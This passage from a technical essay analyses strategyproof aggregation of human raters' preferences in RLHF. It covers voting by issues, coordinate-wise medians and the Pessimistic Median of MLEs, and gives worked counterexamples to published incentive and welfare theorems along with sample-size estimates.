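Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the need for independent features by letting people vote on something else. They consider a model that meets a stream of queries, each with a prompt and two candidate responses, and has to choose one response each time. For query j, let αⱼ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. A model with weight vector θ picks the first response with probability σ(⟨θ, αⱼ⟩), as a Bradley-Terry rater would. Its impact is the vector

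ψ(θ) = E[(σ(⟨θ, αⱼ⟩) − 1/2) αⱼ],

where the expectation runs over the queries that the model will meet in use. A rater's welfare, compared with that under a model that flips a coin, is the inner product of the rater's weights and this impact. The impact thus takes over the role of the policy's feature vector.

The impact space is the set of all impacts that some model can achieve or approach. It is a zonotope, a shape made by adding up line segments, here one for each query. Its points are the averages of the vectors tⱼαⱼ, where each tⱼ can be any number between −1/2 and 1/2, independently of the others. Weight vectors can't produce every combination of the tⱼ, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any combination, some weight vector has the same impact if that impact is in the interior of the zonotope. If it is on the boundary, weight vectors can get arbitrarily close to it.

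If the two responses differ only in detail in some queries and only in caution in the others, the zonotope is a rectangle. Adding a third type of query, in which the first response has one unit more detail and two units more caution, makes it a hexagon. The features are then no longer independent, but the queries still are, because the answer to one does not limit the answer to another.

Under a rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues, each rater votes on every query for the response that their reported weights favour. A function fⱼ turns the votes on query j into a number between −1 and 1. This number must not decrease when a rater switches to the first response, and must be 1 or −1 when all raters agree. The target impact is then ½E[fⱼαⱼ].

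Every such rule is strategyproof for the same reason the vote on features is. Query j contributes ½fⱼ⟨θᵢ, αⱼ⟩ to rater i's welfare. A rater who prefers the first response wants fⱼ to be as high as possible, and an honest vote makes it highest. In the example with responses a and b, a majority vote on that single query picks b, and rater 1 has no reason to lie.

Applied to the three raters from the running example and three equally common queries, majority voting works as follows.

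| First response minus second | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | −1 | −1 | Second response |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 | First response |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 1 | First response |

The entries are reward differences, but the vote uses only their signs. The impact is (0, 1/2) and average welfare is 1/3. A model that followed the average weights would choose the first response every time and achieve average welfare of 5/9, so voting on queries also loses welfare by ignoring how strongly raters prefer a response.

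Another member of the family is random dictatorship, in which the learner picks a rater at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and answers as that rater would. Its welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. This can happen when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority leans weakly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues generally did not find this pattern in the real preference data they examined.

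Ordinary pooled RLHF also belongs to the family, and is strategyproof, in the limiting case where raters always choose the response they prefer, without Bradley-Terry noise, and the training queries match those in use. The pooled model then has the same impact as a vote in which fⱼ is the balance of votes on query j.

This guarantee is consistent with the earlier point that pooled training ranks responses by Borda score and so invites misreporting, because that point concerns a system that outputs only the top-ranked response. Here the model answers pairwise queries with probabilities, and each vote shifts the outcome slightly in the direction the voter wants. The guarantee also fails in this setting when answers are noisy, because a rater who honestly picks the better response 73% of the time would gain by picking it every time.

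Voting by issues also has demanding requirements. The designer must know, at least approximately, which queries the model will receive. Each query must also come with two ready-made responses, although a chatbot composes its answers from scratch.

### When people have ideal points

The case for the coordinate-wise median is stronger when people want an outcome near an ideal point. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, studies this problem in any number of dimensions. Each person names an ideal point and wants the rule to select a point as close to it as possible in straight-line distance, as when a town decides where to build a library. A rule's approximation ratio is the total distance from the ideal points to the selected point, divided by the smallest possible total, in the worst case over all sets of ideal points.

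Jia proves that, for three or more people, the coordinate-wise median has the lowest ratio of all deterministic strategyproof rules that are anonymous (they ignore who submitted which report). Its ratio is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, for any number of people and dimensions.

The proof depends on a rigidity theorem, which shows that there are few alternatives to the median. The theorem covers anonymous strategyproof rules with three further properties: if everyone reports the same point, the rule selects it; if all reports shift by the same amount, the outcome shifts with them; and no single person can move the outcome arbitrarily far. Any such rule must work along one fixed set of perpendicular axes and select a fixed rank on each, such as the third-smallest report, but never the smallest or the largest.

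Jia first shows that any anonymous rule with a lower ratio than the median could be converted into one of these fixed-rank rules without raising its ratio. Jia then uses the fact that reflecting an axis turns the third-smallest report into the third-largest without changing the ratio. On every axis, the median lies between a fixed-rank rule's outcome and its mirror image. Total distance is convex in the selected point, so the median's total distance can't exceed the largest total among the mirrored outcomes.

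A rule that isn't anonymous can sometimes do better than the median. With four people and at least three dimensions, counting one person's report twice gives a ratio of √2, about 1.41, while the median's is at least 1.49. Jia shows that this advantage disappears as the number of people grows.

These theorems do not carry over to linear rewards. A person with an ideal point is worse off when the outcome overshoots it, but a rater with a positive weight on detail always wants more detail, so she has no ideal point. In Jia's model, everyone also loses one unit of utility per unit of distance from their ideal point, so nobody can care more than anyone else about a given distance. With linear rewards, one rater can care ten times as much as another about the same change, which is why the median's welfare can fall to zero or below while the optimum is positive.

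A rater who cares about the policy may also gain from a lie that someone who wants the median close to their own weights would not tell. In the example with responses a and b, honest reports put the median at (0.5, 0.4), which is 0.5 away from rater 1's true weights of (1, 0.4). Rater 1's lie moved the median to (0.5, 0.2), about 0.54 away, but rater 1 still gained because they cared about the policy.

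## Several raters whose rewards are estimated: what a false report can gain

Exaggeration has no effect under the coordinate-wise median when the learner has the exact reported weights, because only the signs of the weights matter. But it can benefit a rater when the learner has to estimate the weights from noisy answers. A rater with a strong preference answers more consistently, so the learner can estimate the sign of that preference with more certainty. A rater with a weak preference may therefore want to pretend to have a strong one.

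Voting on queries removes this incentive only because Wojtowicz and colleagues leave estimation out of their model, so the learner already knows which way each rater would vote. Kleine Buening and colleagues study the case where even that is uncertain.

### From ellipsoids to a set of medians

Pessimistic Median of MLEs builds a confidence ellipsoid Cᵢ for each rater i in the same way as for a single rater, but with a radius r proportional to √((d + log(k/δ))/n). The radius contains log(k/δ), where a single rater needed only log(1/δ), because all k ellipsoids should contain the weights behind their data at the same time. The learner then scores each policy by its worst case over the set of medians

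𝒞 = {med(θ₁, …, θₖ) : θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ for every i}.

To form a median, the learner picks one whole vector from each ellipsoid. It can't combine the lowest plausible first weight with the lowest plausible second weight unless some vector in the ellipsoid has both. This restriction affects the raters' incentives.

With one feature, each ellipsoid is an interval, and so is the set of medians. Its lower end L is the median of the raters' lower ends, and its upper end U is the median of their upper ends. If the policy can set the feature to any level z from −1 to 1, the worst-case score is Lz when z is positive and Uz when z is negative. The learner therefore picks 1 if L is positive, −1 if U is negative, and 0 if the interval from L to U contains zero.

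### Exaggeration on one feature

Suppose rater 1 has a true weight of 0.3 and answers honestly, which gives the interval (−0.2, 0.8). The other two raters have the intervals (0.4, 1.4) and (−1.5, −0.5).

| | Rater 1 honest | Rater 1 answers as if the weight were 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's interval | (−0.2, 0.8) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Rater 2's interval | (0.4, 1.4) | (0.4, 1.4) |
| Rater 3's interval | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) |
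| Interval of medians | (−0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 1.4) |
| Policy | 0 | 1 |
| Rater 1's true utility | 0 | 0.3 |

The other two raters disagree, so rater 1 has the deciding vote, but the sign of that vote is uncertain if rater 1 answers honestly. An honest rater 1, comparing two responses that differ by one unit of the feature, picks the one with more of it 57% of the time. If rater 1 instead picks that response 88% of the time, the sign is clear.

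The gain is small because the preference is weak. If rater 1's true weight were 3, honest answers would already have given an interval well above zero. More data can also remove the need to exaggerate. If an interval extends two standard errors to each side, a half-width of 0.5 corresponds to about 65 comparisons between responses one unit apart. Four times as many comparisons would reduce the half-width to 0.25. An honest estimate of 0.3 would then give the interval (0.05, 0.55), and the learner would pick 1.

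Pessimism makes this temptation worse. Suppose the other two raters' intervals are fixed and rater 1's honest estimate is normally distributed around 0.3 with a standard error of 0.25. A learner that followed the sign of the median estimate would pick the wrong level about 12% of the time, so rater 1 would gain about 0.07 on average by exaggerating. The pessimistic learner picks the safe level, 0, nearly 79% of the time, and the average gain is about 0.24. Over all possible true weights, the largest average gain is about 0.34 standard errors without pessimism and 1.05 with it.

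Poor coverage is therefore still the reason to use pessimism, as it was with a single rater, and incentives are a reason not to. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise name estimation error and the pessimistic choice of median as the main reasons their rule is only approximately strategyproof.

### The theorem and uniform coverage

Their incentive theorem assumes that the policies' feature vectors fill a box. For every rater i, whatever the other raters' data and whatever false weights rater i adopts, the gain from misreporting is at most

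C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is a constant and κᵢ is rater i's uniform coverage,

κᵢ = max √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z),

where the maximum runs over the feature vectors z of all available policies. A large κᵢ means that rater i's comparisons say little about at least one policy. Since Σᵢ depends only on which pairs the rater saw, no rater can change κᵢ by answering differently.

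How large κᵢ is depends on the mix of pairs. Suppose there are two features, each between −1 and 1.

| Pairs that the rater compared | Coverage of (1, 1) | Coverage of (1, −1) | κᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half differ by (1, 0), half by (0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% differ by (1, 0), 10% by (0, 1) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 95% differ by (1, 1), 5% by (1, −1) | 1.03 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

In the last row, the two features nearly always rise together, so the comparisons give a good estimate of the sum of the weights but a poor one of their difference. If (1, 1) is the best policy, these data are the best of the three for welfare and the worst for the incentive bound. Shrinking the bound to the size that (1, 1) alone would need takes about 19 times as many comparisons.

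The difference arises because the two arguments use different benchmarks. The welfare argument, as in the single-rater case, only requires the learner to do nearly as well as one fixed policy, the optimal one. The incentive argument compares the learner with the policy it would choose if it had rater i's exact weights, and that policy depends on the other raters' answers. The theorem allows those answers to be anything, so the benchmark could be any policy, and the proof takes the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues themselves call this step arguably coarse.

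They also remark that a weaker guarantee needs less coverage. They state that if honesty only has to be an equilibrium, meaning that it is nearly the best response when all the other raters are honest, then it is enough to cover the policy that honest reporting produces. Taken literally, that can't be right, because in the one-feature example honest reporting leads to the policy 0, whose coverage number is also 0, yet rater 1 gains 0.3 by exaggerating. The policy that needs coverage is the one the learner would choose if it knew rater 1's weight, which is 1 in the example. Requiring only an equilibrium still helps, because honest answers from the others narrow down which policy this is.

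*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also offers an equilibrium guarantee instead of strategyproofness. In its model, each group of people cares only about how often the policy gives its favourite response. The method limits what a group can gain by misreporting in equilibrium, and a group's best strategy is still to name its true favourite.

### What the constants hide

Kleine Buening and colleagues summarize the theorem as a gain of order √(d/n), which leaves out κᵢ, but κᵢ also grows with the number of features d. If every feature of every response lies between −1 and 1, two responses differ by at most 2 on each feature, so every diagonal entry of Σᵢ is at most 4 and every diagonal entry of Σᵢ⁻¹ is at least 1/4. The average of zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z over all corners z of the box [−1, 1]ᵈ is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σᵢ⁻¹, which is at least d/4, so some corner has a coverage number of at least √d/2.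 The bound therefore grows at least in proportion to d/√n.

The constant C also contains the factor 1/γ from the single-rater bound. This factor grows exponentially with LB, the largest possible reward. A box from −1 to 1 in d dimensions has corners at distance √d from the origin, so L is at least √d. With 100 features and weight vectors of length up to 1, 1/γ is about 22,000 or more.

Having several decision steps also increases 1/γ. The theorem extends to tasks such as a conversation with H turns, where raters compare whole conversations and the learner adds up the features over all turns. A policy's feature vector is then an average over the situations the policy leads to, and the box assumption has to hold for these averages. The bound keeps its form, but HLB replaces LB in γ. When LB is 1, going from one turn to ten raises 1/γ from about 5 to about 22,000.

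### A proof for interval confidence sets

An incentive bound has a short proof if the learner replaces each ellipsoid with one interval per feature. The simplest choice is the smallest box containing the ellipsoid. For rater i and feature j, the interval then extends r√((Σᵢ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) on each side of the estimate.

When each rater has an interval for each feature, the set of medians is also a box, with an interval from Lⱼ to Uⱼ for feature j. A policy's worst-case score is a sum with one term per feature, so the learner can choose 1, −1 or 0 for each feature separately, as in the one-feature example. A rater's answers affect feature j only through that rater's interval for feature j.

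Suppose there is one feature and an odd number of raters, and rater i's true weight t is positive. The negative case is symmetric. Let [a, b] be the interval that honest answers produce, and assume it contains t. There are four possible situations under honest reporting.

- The policy is 1. This is already the best level for rater i.
- The policy is −1. Then more than half of the raters have an upper end below zero. Rater i isn't one of them, since b is at least t. The others force −1 whatever rater i reports.
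- The policy is 0 and a is positive. Then more than half of the raters have a lower end at or below zero, and again rater i isn't one of them. No report can raise the policy to 1.
- The policy is 0 and a is zero or negative. Here a lie may raise the policy to 1, which gains t. But both 0 and t lie in [a, b], so t is at most b − a, the width of the interval.

A false report therefore gains at most the width of the honest interval on each feature, so its total gain is at most the sum of rater i's widths over all features. In the one-feature example, rater 1 gained 0.3, which is less than the interval's width of 1.

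The argument covers any false report. Rater i could answer at random, imitate another rater, or draw honest answers and then flip the inconvenient ones. The theorem of Kleine Buening and colleagues does not cover this last kind of lie. The other raters may lie too, and their answers need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Only rater i's own honest intervals have to contain the truth. The widths of these intervals depend on the questions, not the answers, so a designer can calculate the bound before anyone answers.

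ε-strategyproofness is defined by the average gain, which includes the rare cases where an honest interval misses the true weight. These cases have a total probability of at most δ. In them, rater i can lose at most twice the sum of the absolute weights, which is at most 2B√d. Setting δ = 1/n adds at most 2B√d/n to ε and widens the intervals only by a logarithmic factor.

### Two gaps in the proof for ellipsoids

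The proof for ellipsoids in the March 2025 preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues has three stages. The first assumes the learner knows all the weights, in which case the median rule is exactly strategyproof on a box. The second assumes the learner knows rater i's weights but has only ellipsoids for the others. The third also allows for uncertainty about rater i's weights.

The second stage's argument that honesty is still exactly optimal works for intervals, because they form a box and a rater can consider each feature separately. It doesn't carry over to an ellipsoid, which links the features. Suppose the learner knows that rater 1's weights are (1, 1) and rater 3's are (5, −5). Rater 2's ellipse is centred at (0.05, 0.05), and each weight lies between −0.05 and 0.15. Rater 2 saw the pairs in the last row of the coverage table, so the ellipse is narrow along the sum of the weights and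 wide along their difference. Either weight alone could be negative, but their sum lies between about 0.055 and 0.145.

| Rater 1 reports | First weight of the median | Second weight of the median | Policy | Rater 1's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the truth | 1 | Rater 2's, of unclear sign | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | Rater 2's | Rater 2's | (1, 1) | 2 |

Under honest reporting, the first weight of the median comes from rater 1 and the second from rater 2. The second weight could be negative, so the learner sets the second feature to 0. When rater 1 pretends to dislike the first feature, both weights of the median come from rater 2. Their sum is now known to be positive, so the learner sets both features to 1. Rater 1 loses nothing on the first feature and gains one unit on the second, while rater 3 loses 5. Rater 1 can also succeed with a subtler lie by reporting (0.01, 1),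 which feigns near-indifference to the first feature.

This contradicts the theorem as well as its proof. Rater 1's gain stays at 1 as rater 2's ellipse shrinks and its centre approaches zero. For any large n, rater 2 can produce such an ellipse by choosing the response with more of both features slightly more than half the time and splitting evenly on the other pairs. As n grows, rater 1's confidence set shrinks around (1, 1), and with good coverage the theorem's bound on rater 1's gain falls to zero. In the abstract of the later NeurIPS version, Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same general claim, that the rule is approximately strategyproof under suitable coverage assumptions.

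The practical danger is limited, because rater 1 has to know roughly where rater 2's ellipse lies, and rater 2 has to be close to indifferent. If the other raters are honest and have fixed, nonzero weights, enough data will determine the sign of every weight, and rater 1 can no longer gain this way. However, a dominant-strategy guarantee would let raters answer honestly without considering the others' answers at all, and no such guarantee is possible with ellipsoids.

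The third stage has a separate problem. It compares the policy chosen with rater i's ellipsoid to the benchmark policy chosen with rater i's exact weights. This stage relies on the first policy doing at least as well as the second under the least favourable weights in that ellipsoid, on the grounds that the learner chose the first policy to maximize a worst case. But the learner maximized the worst-case median, which can differ a great deal from rater i's own reward.

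The inequality fails when rater 1 has the ellipse from the last example, with true weights at its centre, and the learner knows that the other two raters have weights (5, 5) and (−5, 5). Rater 1 decides the first feature, and the other two outvote rater 1 on the second. The learner picks (0, 1) when it uses the ellipse and (1, 1) when it uses rater 1's exact weights. Under the least favourable weights in the ellipse, (0, 1) gives rater 1 −0.05 and (1, 1) gives about 0.055, so the policy chosen using the ellipse does worse. Rater 1's possible gain is only 0.05, well within the uncertainty about rater 1's weights, so the example shows that the step is invalid but doesn't contradict the theorem's conclusion.

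Using intervals fixes both steps. In the first example, rater 2's box allows both weights to be −0.05 at once. If rater 1 reports (−1, 1), the learner can no longer rely on the sum being positive, so it picks (0, 0) and rater 1 gets 0 instead of 1. The inequality in the third stage also holds, because the two policies differ only on features where rater i's interval contains zero.

### The price of intervals

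The repair weakens the bound by a factor of up to about √d. The sum of rater i's widths is 2r times the sum of √((Σᵢ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) over all features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the latter sum is at most √d times the square root of the trace of Σᵢ⁻¹, and some corner of the policy box has a coverage number at least as large as this square root. The total gain is therefore at most 2r√d · κᵢ, compared with a constant times r · κᵢ in the theorem for ellipsoids.

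This loss can actually occur. Consider 100 features with uncorrelated estimates, each with an interval that extends 0.1 to either side. Suppose a rater has a true weight just under 0.1 on every feature and the estimates are exactly right, so every interval contains zero. If the other raters are evenly split on every feature, the learner leaves all 100 features at 0, and the rater can gain almost 10 by exaggerating. An ellipsoid with the same half-widths excludes the possibility that all 100 estimates are too high by almost 0.1 at once. It limits their total error to 0.1 × √100 = 1, so a learner using it would choose the rater's favourite policy even if the rater reported truthfully.

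The learner can recover much of the loss by calculating each weight's interval directly. When errors are roughly normal, a joint 95% ellipsoid for 100 weights extends about 11.2 standard errors along each axis. A hundred separate intervals need to extend only about 3.5 standard errors each to all hold together with 95% probability. In the example, using separate intervals reduces the rater's possible gain from about 10 to about 3. With large samples, such intervals restore the theorem's rate of κᵢ√(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. But Zhu and colleagues' error bound doesn't provide these intervals, because it controls only the combined error of all d weights.

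### Computing the worst median

Intervals also make the rule easy to run. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no procedure for finding a policy's worst median, and with ellipsoids, computing it exactly can be very hard even for a single policy.

In an example with three raters, raters 1 and 2 have identical ellipsoids, centred at zero with axes along the features, and rater 3's weights are all far below zero. The median on each feature is then the lower of the first two raters' weights. To find the worst median for the policy (1, 1, …, 1), the learner must choose which of these two raters supplies the low value on each feature. Each rater's ellipsoid limits the combined size of that rater's low values, so the sum of the medians is lowest when the features are divided between the two raters as evenly as possible.

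Let aⱼ be the squared half-width of the ellipsoids on feature j. If rater 1 supplies features whose aⱼ add up to A, and rater 2 supplies the rest, whose aⱼ add up to A′, the lowest possible total is −(√A + √A′). This is smallest when A = A′. If the aⱼ are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the even split {4, 1} and {3, 2} gives −4.47, while {4, 3} and {2, 1} gives −4.38.

Finding the exact worst median can therefore determine whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every input would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. An approximate score is easy to find in this example, and a heuristic might do well on real data. But an approximate minimum can overstate a policy's guaranteed value, and the incentive analysis assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum.

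With intervals, the learner inverts one d × d matrix per rater to get the widths, then takes the median of the k lower ends and the median of the k upper ends for each feature. On a box, these 2d medians determine the policy directly. Without a box, the score is the sum over features of the smaller of Lⱼzⱼ and Uⱼzⱼ. If the available policies are mixtures of a finite list, the learner can maximize that sum with a linear program, although the incentive bound no longer applies.

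## How many raters and comparisons the rule needs

A rule that ignores every report is strategyproof, as Huang and colleagues point out, so an incentive guarantee is worth little unless the resulting policy is also good. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a welfare bound for honest raters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's suboptimality is at most

C₁ · √(d log(k/δ)/k) + C₂ · k · √((d + log(k/δ))/n) · maxᵢ √(z\*ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z\*).

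Here z\* is the feature vector of the welfare-maximizing policy, and the last factor is its optimal-policy coverage in the data of the rater who covers it worst. The theory gives no values for the constants. C₁ contains the spread of the weights across raters, and C₂ contains the factor 1/γ from the single-rater bound.

The first term is the welfare lost by optimizing for the raters' median weights when social welfare depends on their average. The second is the welfare lost by having to estimate the weights.

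### Where the two terms come from

Write a for the average of the raters' true weight vectors, m for their coordinate-wise median, S(z) for the pessimistic score of a policy with features z, and ẑ for the features of the policy that the learner picks. The suboptimality is then

⟨a, z\* − ẑ⟩ = ⟨a − m, z\* − ẑ⟩ + [⟨m, z\*⟩ − S(z\*)] + [S(z\*) − S(ẑ)] + [S(ẑ) − ⟨m, ẑ⟩].

If every confidence set contains its rater's true weights, the last two brackets are at most zero for the same reasons as with a single rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a longer derivation that uses the set of plausible averages, but the two extra terms it introduces cancel.

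Two parts are left. The inner product ⟨a − m, z\* − ẑ⟩ is the gap between mean and median, and a lemma on how medians concentrate is supposed to make it shrink like √(d/k). The bracket ⟨m, z\*⟩ − S(z\*) is the amount by which estimation error lowers the score of the best policy. To bound it, the proof replaces the true weights with plausible ones, one rater at a time. Each replacement changes the median by at most that rater's estimation error, and adding up the k bounds produces the factor k.

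### The bound in numbers

Suppose there are ten features, the coverage is 1, and each term should be at most 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term, √(10/k), falls to 0.1 with k = 1,000 raters. The second term is then 1,000 · √(10/n), which falls to 0.1 when each rater makes n = 1 billion comparisons. At one comparison every ten seconds without a break, that would take each rater about 317 years.

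In general, the two conditions give k = d/ε² and n = d³/ε⁶ for a target of ε per term. Halving the target therefore takes four times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons from each.

These figures are still optimistic. A coverage of 1 is possible only if most comparisons vary the features together in the direction of the best policy, and nobody knows that direction in advance. If the two responses in each pair differ by one unit on all ten features, with random signs, the coverage of any corner of the box is √10, and n rises tenfold. If each pair differs on only one feature, the coverage is 10 and n rises a hundredfold. The factor 1/γ² multiplies n by at least another 16.

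Taken literally, the bound also implies that a designer should recruit few raters. With ten features and 1,000 comparisons from each rater, the bound is lowest at six raters, at about 1.9, and rises to about 100 at 1,000 raters. It tends to zero only if the number of comparisons per rater, n, grows faster than the square of the number of raters, k².

### One rater, identical raters and the lower bound

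With one rater, the median and the average are the same vector, so the first term disappears. This leaves Zhu and colleagues' bound for the pessimistic MLE, and 1,000 comparisons are enough for a target of 0.1.

The first term also disappears when all k raters have the same weights, but the factor k in the second term stays. A thousand people who agree about everything would each have to supply a million times as many comparisons as one of them would alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues attribute the factor k to taking a median over the confidence sets.

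Medians of identical sources can do much better than this. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied k machines that each hold n data points from one common source, when some machines may send arbitrary false messages. One of their methods takes the coordinate-wise median of the machines' gradients, the vectors that indicate how to adjust the model at each training step. If no machine misbehaves, its error is of order

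1/√(nk) + 1/n,

leaving out the dependence on d and logarithms. With 100 machines and 100 data points each, that is 0.02, compared with 0.1 for one machine alone. The standard analysis of such medians had only shown that they are as accurate as a single machine. Yin and colleagues improved on it by using the fact that an average over many data points is nearly normal and so nearly symmetric. The median of many symmetric errors lies close to zero, and the 1/n term reflects the remaining skewness.

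The pessimistic rule loses this gain. With one feature and k identical raters whose intervals all extend h to either side of their estimates, the lower end of the interval of medians is the median estimate minus h. Adding raters makes the median estimate more accurate, but the learner still subtracts h however many raters there are.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also remark that no RLHF algorithm can have a worst-case suboptimality below order √(d/n), and they point to a construction like the one Zhu and colleagues used. That construction has a single dataset of n comparisons, so it settles the case of one rater but not the case of many. If a learner knew that all k raters were identical, it could pool their kn comparisons and reach √(d/(kn)). Even when raters differ, independent errors partly cancel in an average. How the lower bound should depend on k remains open.

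### The factor k is avoidable

A median can't change by more than the largest change in any of its inputs. Lowering every input by exactly h lowers the median by exactly h, and smaller reductions can't lower it more.

Suppose five raters have weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a feature, and each plausible weight is 0.5 below the true one. Replacing them one at a time gives the following medians.

| Weights after the replacement | Median | Change in the median | What the proof allows |
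|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Each step in the proof allows for the largest possible change, but the changes can't all be that large.

A better bound follows most easily for interval confidence sets. Let hⱼ be the largest half-width of any rater's interval for feature j. If every interval contains the true weight, each lower end is at most 2hⱼ below it, so the median of the lower ends is at most 2hⱼ below the true median. The same holds for the upper ends. No level of a feature exceeds 1 in size, so the pessimistic score of the best policy falls at most

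2(h₁ + … + h_d)

below its value under the true median. This expression has no factor of k.

To compare it with the original bound, suppose all raters judge the same mix of pairs and so share one matrix Σ. If the intervals come from boxes around the ellipsoids, hⱼ = r√((Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ), where r is the radius. By the Cauchy–Schwarz step that gave the incentive bound for intervals, the sum of the hⱼ is at most r√d times the uniform coverage, so √d replaces the factor k, up to a constant factor. If raters judge different mixes, each feature may have a different worst rater, and the factor can rise to d.

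With d = 10 and a coverage of 1, the condition is now √10 · √(10/n) = 0.1, so n = 10,000. That is about 28 hours of work at ten seconds per comparison. Directly calculating each weight's interval removes another factor of √d, as it does for the incentive bound.

| Bound on the estimation term | Comparisons per rater | Total for 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Original, k√(d/n) | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
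| Intervals from ellipsoids, √d · √(d/n) | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Intervals calculated directly, √(d/n) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The figures in the last two rows are too low. The earlier minimum of √d/2 for uniform coverage is about 1.6 for ten features, which raises both figures by a factor of at least 2.5. In the design where all ten features differ at random by one unit, the factor is 10, so the middle row becomes 100,000 comparisons per rater.

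The improved bound, without k, holds for Pessimistic Median of MLEs as published. Each ellipsoid fits inside its box, so every median formed from the ellipsoids can also be formed from the boxes. The best policy's worst case over the ellipsoids is therefore no lower than over the boxes. A real language model would still need a great deal of data. With 4,000 features and the same target, the middle row becomes 1.6 billion comparisons per rater.

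### Good coverage of the best policy is not enough

The derivation replaces optimal-policy coverage with uniform coverage. Covering the best policy is enough with one rater, but the original proof does not justify using that smaller coverage number for the median. When the learner changes one rater's vector, each entry of the median moves by no more than the matching entry of that vector, but some entries may move fully and others not at all. Errors that cancel within one rater's vector therefore need not cancel in the median.

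Three raters who agree completely can show this. Let all of them have weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and let each feature range from −1 to 1, so the best policy is (1, 1, 1) and is worth 0.3 to everyone. In 99% of the pairs they judge, the two responses differ by (1, 1, 1), and the remaining pairs trade one feature for another. The comparisons then determine the sum of the three weights well and the individual weights poorly. Suppose the estimates are exactly right and the ellipsoids have a radius of 0.05. Each rater's own ellipsoid puts the sum between about 0.25 and 0.35, but it also contains vectors like these:

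| | Plausible weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | (−0.1, −0.1, 0.5) | 0.3 |
| Rater 2 | (−0.1, 0.5, −0.1) | 0.3 |
| Rater 3 | (0.5, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 |

The policy (1, 1, 1) has a negative score because (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) is in the set of medians. No policy has a positive score, so the learner leaves every feature at 0 and loses 0.3. With data from any one of these raters, it would have picked (1, 1, 1), with a guaranteed value of about 0.25.

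The optimal-policy coverage in this example is almost exactly 1. Making the trade-off pairs rarer widens the ellipsoids in the directions those pairs measure but hardly changes the coverage of (1, 1, 1). With true weights chosen to match, the loss can exceed any fixed multiple of the stated bound. The welfare bound for identical raters is therefore false with optimal-policy coverage, and so is the general theorem, which includes this case. The comparisons have to measure each feature separately, even if all raters are honest and the designer cares only about welfare.

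### A gap that does not close

The estimation term shrinks as comparisons accumulate, provided the bound uses the right coverage. The first term has a more fundamental problem, which appears even with one feature and perfect estimates.

Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of 0.1 and 40% have a weight of −1. The median weight is 0.1, so the learner sets the feature to 1. The mean weight is 0.6 · 0.1 − 0.4 · 1 = −0.34, so the best policy sets the feature to −1. Welfare is −0.34 instead of 0.34, a shortfall of 0.68. Recruiting more raters from the same population doesn't help, because a larger sample only resembles that population more closely.

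Kleine Buening and colleagues state in the abstract of their NeurIPS paper that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of raters and samples increase. This population is a counterexample. It also contradicts a corollary that the ratio of achieved to optimal welfare approaches 1 as k grows, since here the ratio stays at −1.

The error is in the lemma on medians. The lemma assumes that the raters' weights are independent draws from a distribution with thin tails, which any bounded distribution has. It concludes that the median and the mean differ by at most about σ/√k on each feature, where σ measures the spread.

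1. Let X be a rater's weight minus the population mean. The median can exceed the mean by t only if at least half of the raters have X ≥ t.
2. Let p be the probability that a single rater has X ≥ t. If p is below 1/2, the probability that at least half of the raters do is at most exp(−2k(1/2 − p)²).
3. Thin tails imply that p is at most exp(−ct²/σ²) for some constant c. The proof concludes that the probability in step 2 is at most exp(−c′kt²/σ²) for another constant c′.

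The conclusion in step 3 needs 1/2 − p to be at least proportional to t/σ. A thin tail guarantees this when t is large, but when t is small, exp(−ct²/σ²) is close to 1, so the bound doesn't show that p is below 1/2. In the example, a weight of 0.1 is 0.44 above the mean, so p is 0.6 for every t from 0 to 0.44. With many raters, a majority almost certainly lies at least t above the mean, so the median does too. The argument therefore fails for small deviations, including those of about σ/√k that the lemma is meant to control.

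The rate of σ/√k does follow if each weight's distribution meets two conditions. The first is symmetry around the mean, which ensures that p can't exceed 1/2 for any positive t. The second is that the share of raters whose weights lie between the mean and the mean plus t is at least proportional to t/σ, which, together with symmetry, makes 1/2 − p large enough. Normally distributed weights satisfy both conditions, and the gap between their median and their average then has a standard deviation of about 0.76σ/√k.

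Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the loss shrinks as more raters take part. Suppose half of the population has a weight of −0.5 and the other half has a weight of 1.5. The distribution is symmetric around 0.5, but with any odd number of raters, the median is −0.5 about half the time. The learner then sets the feature to −1 and loses about 1.

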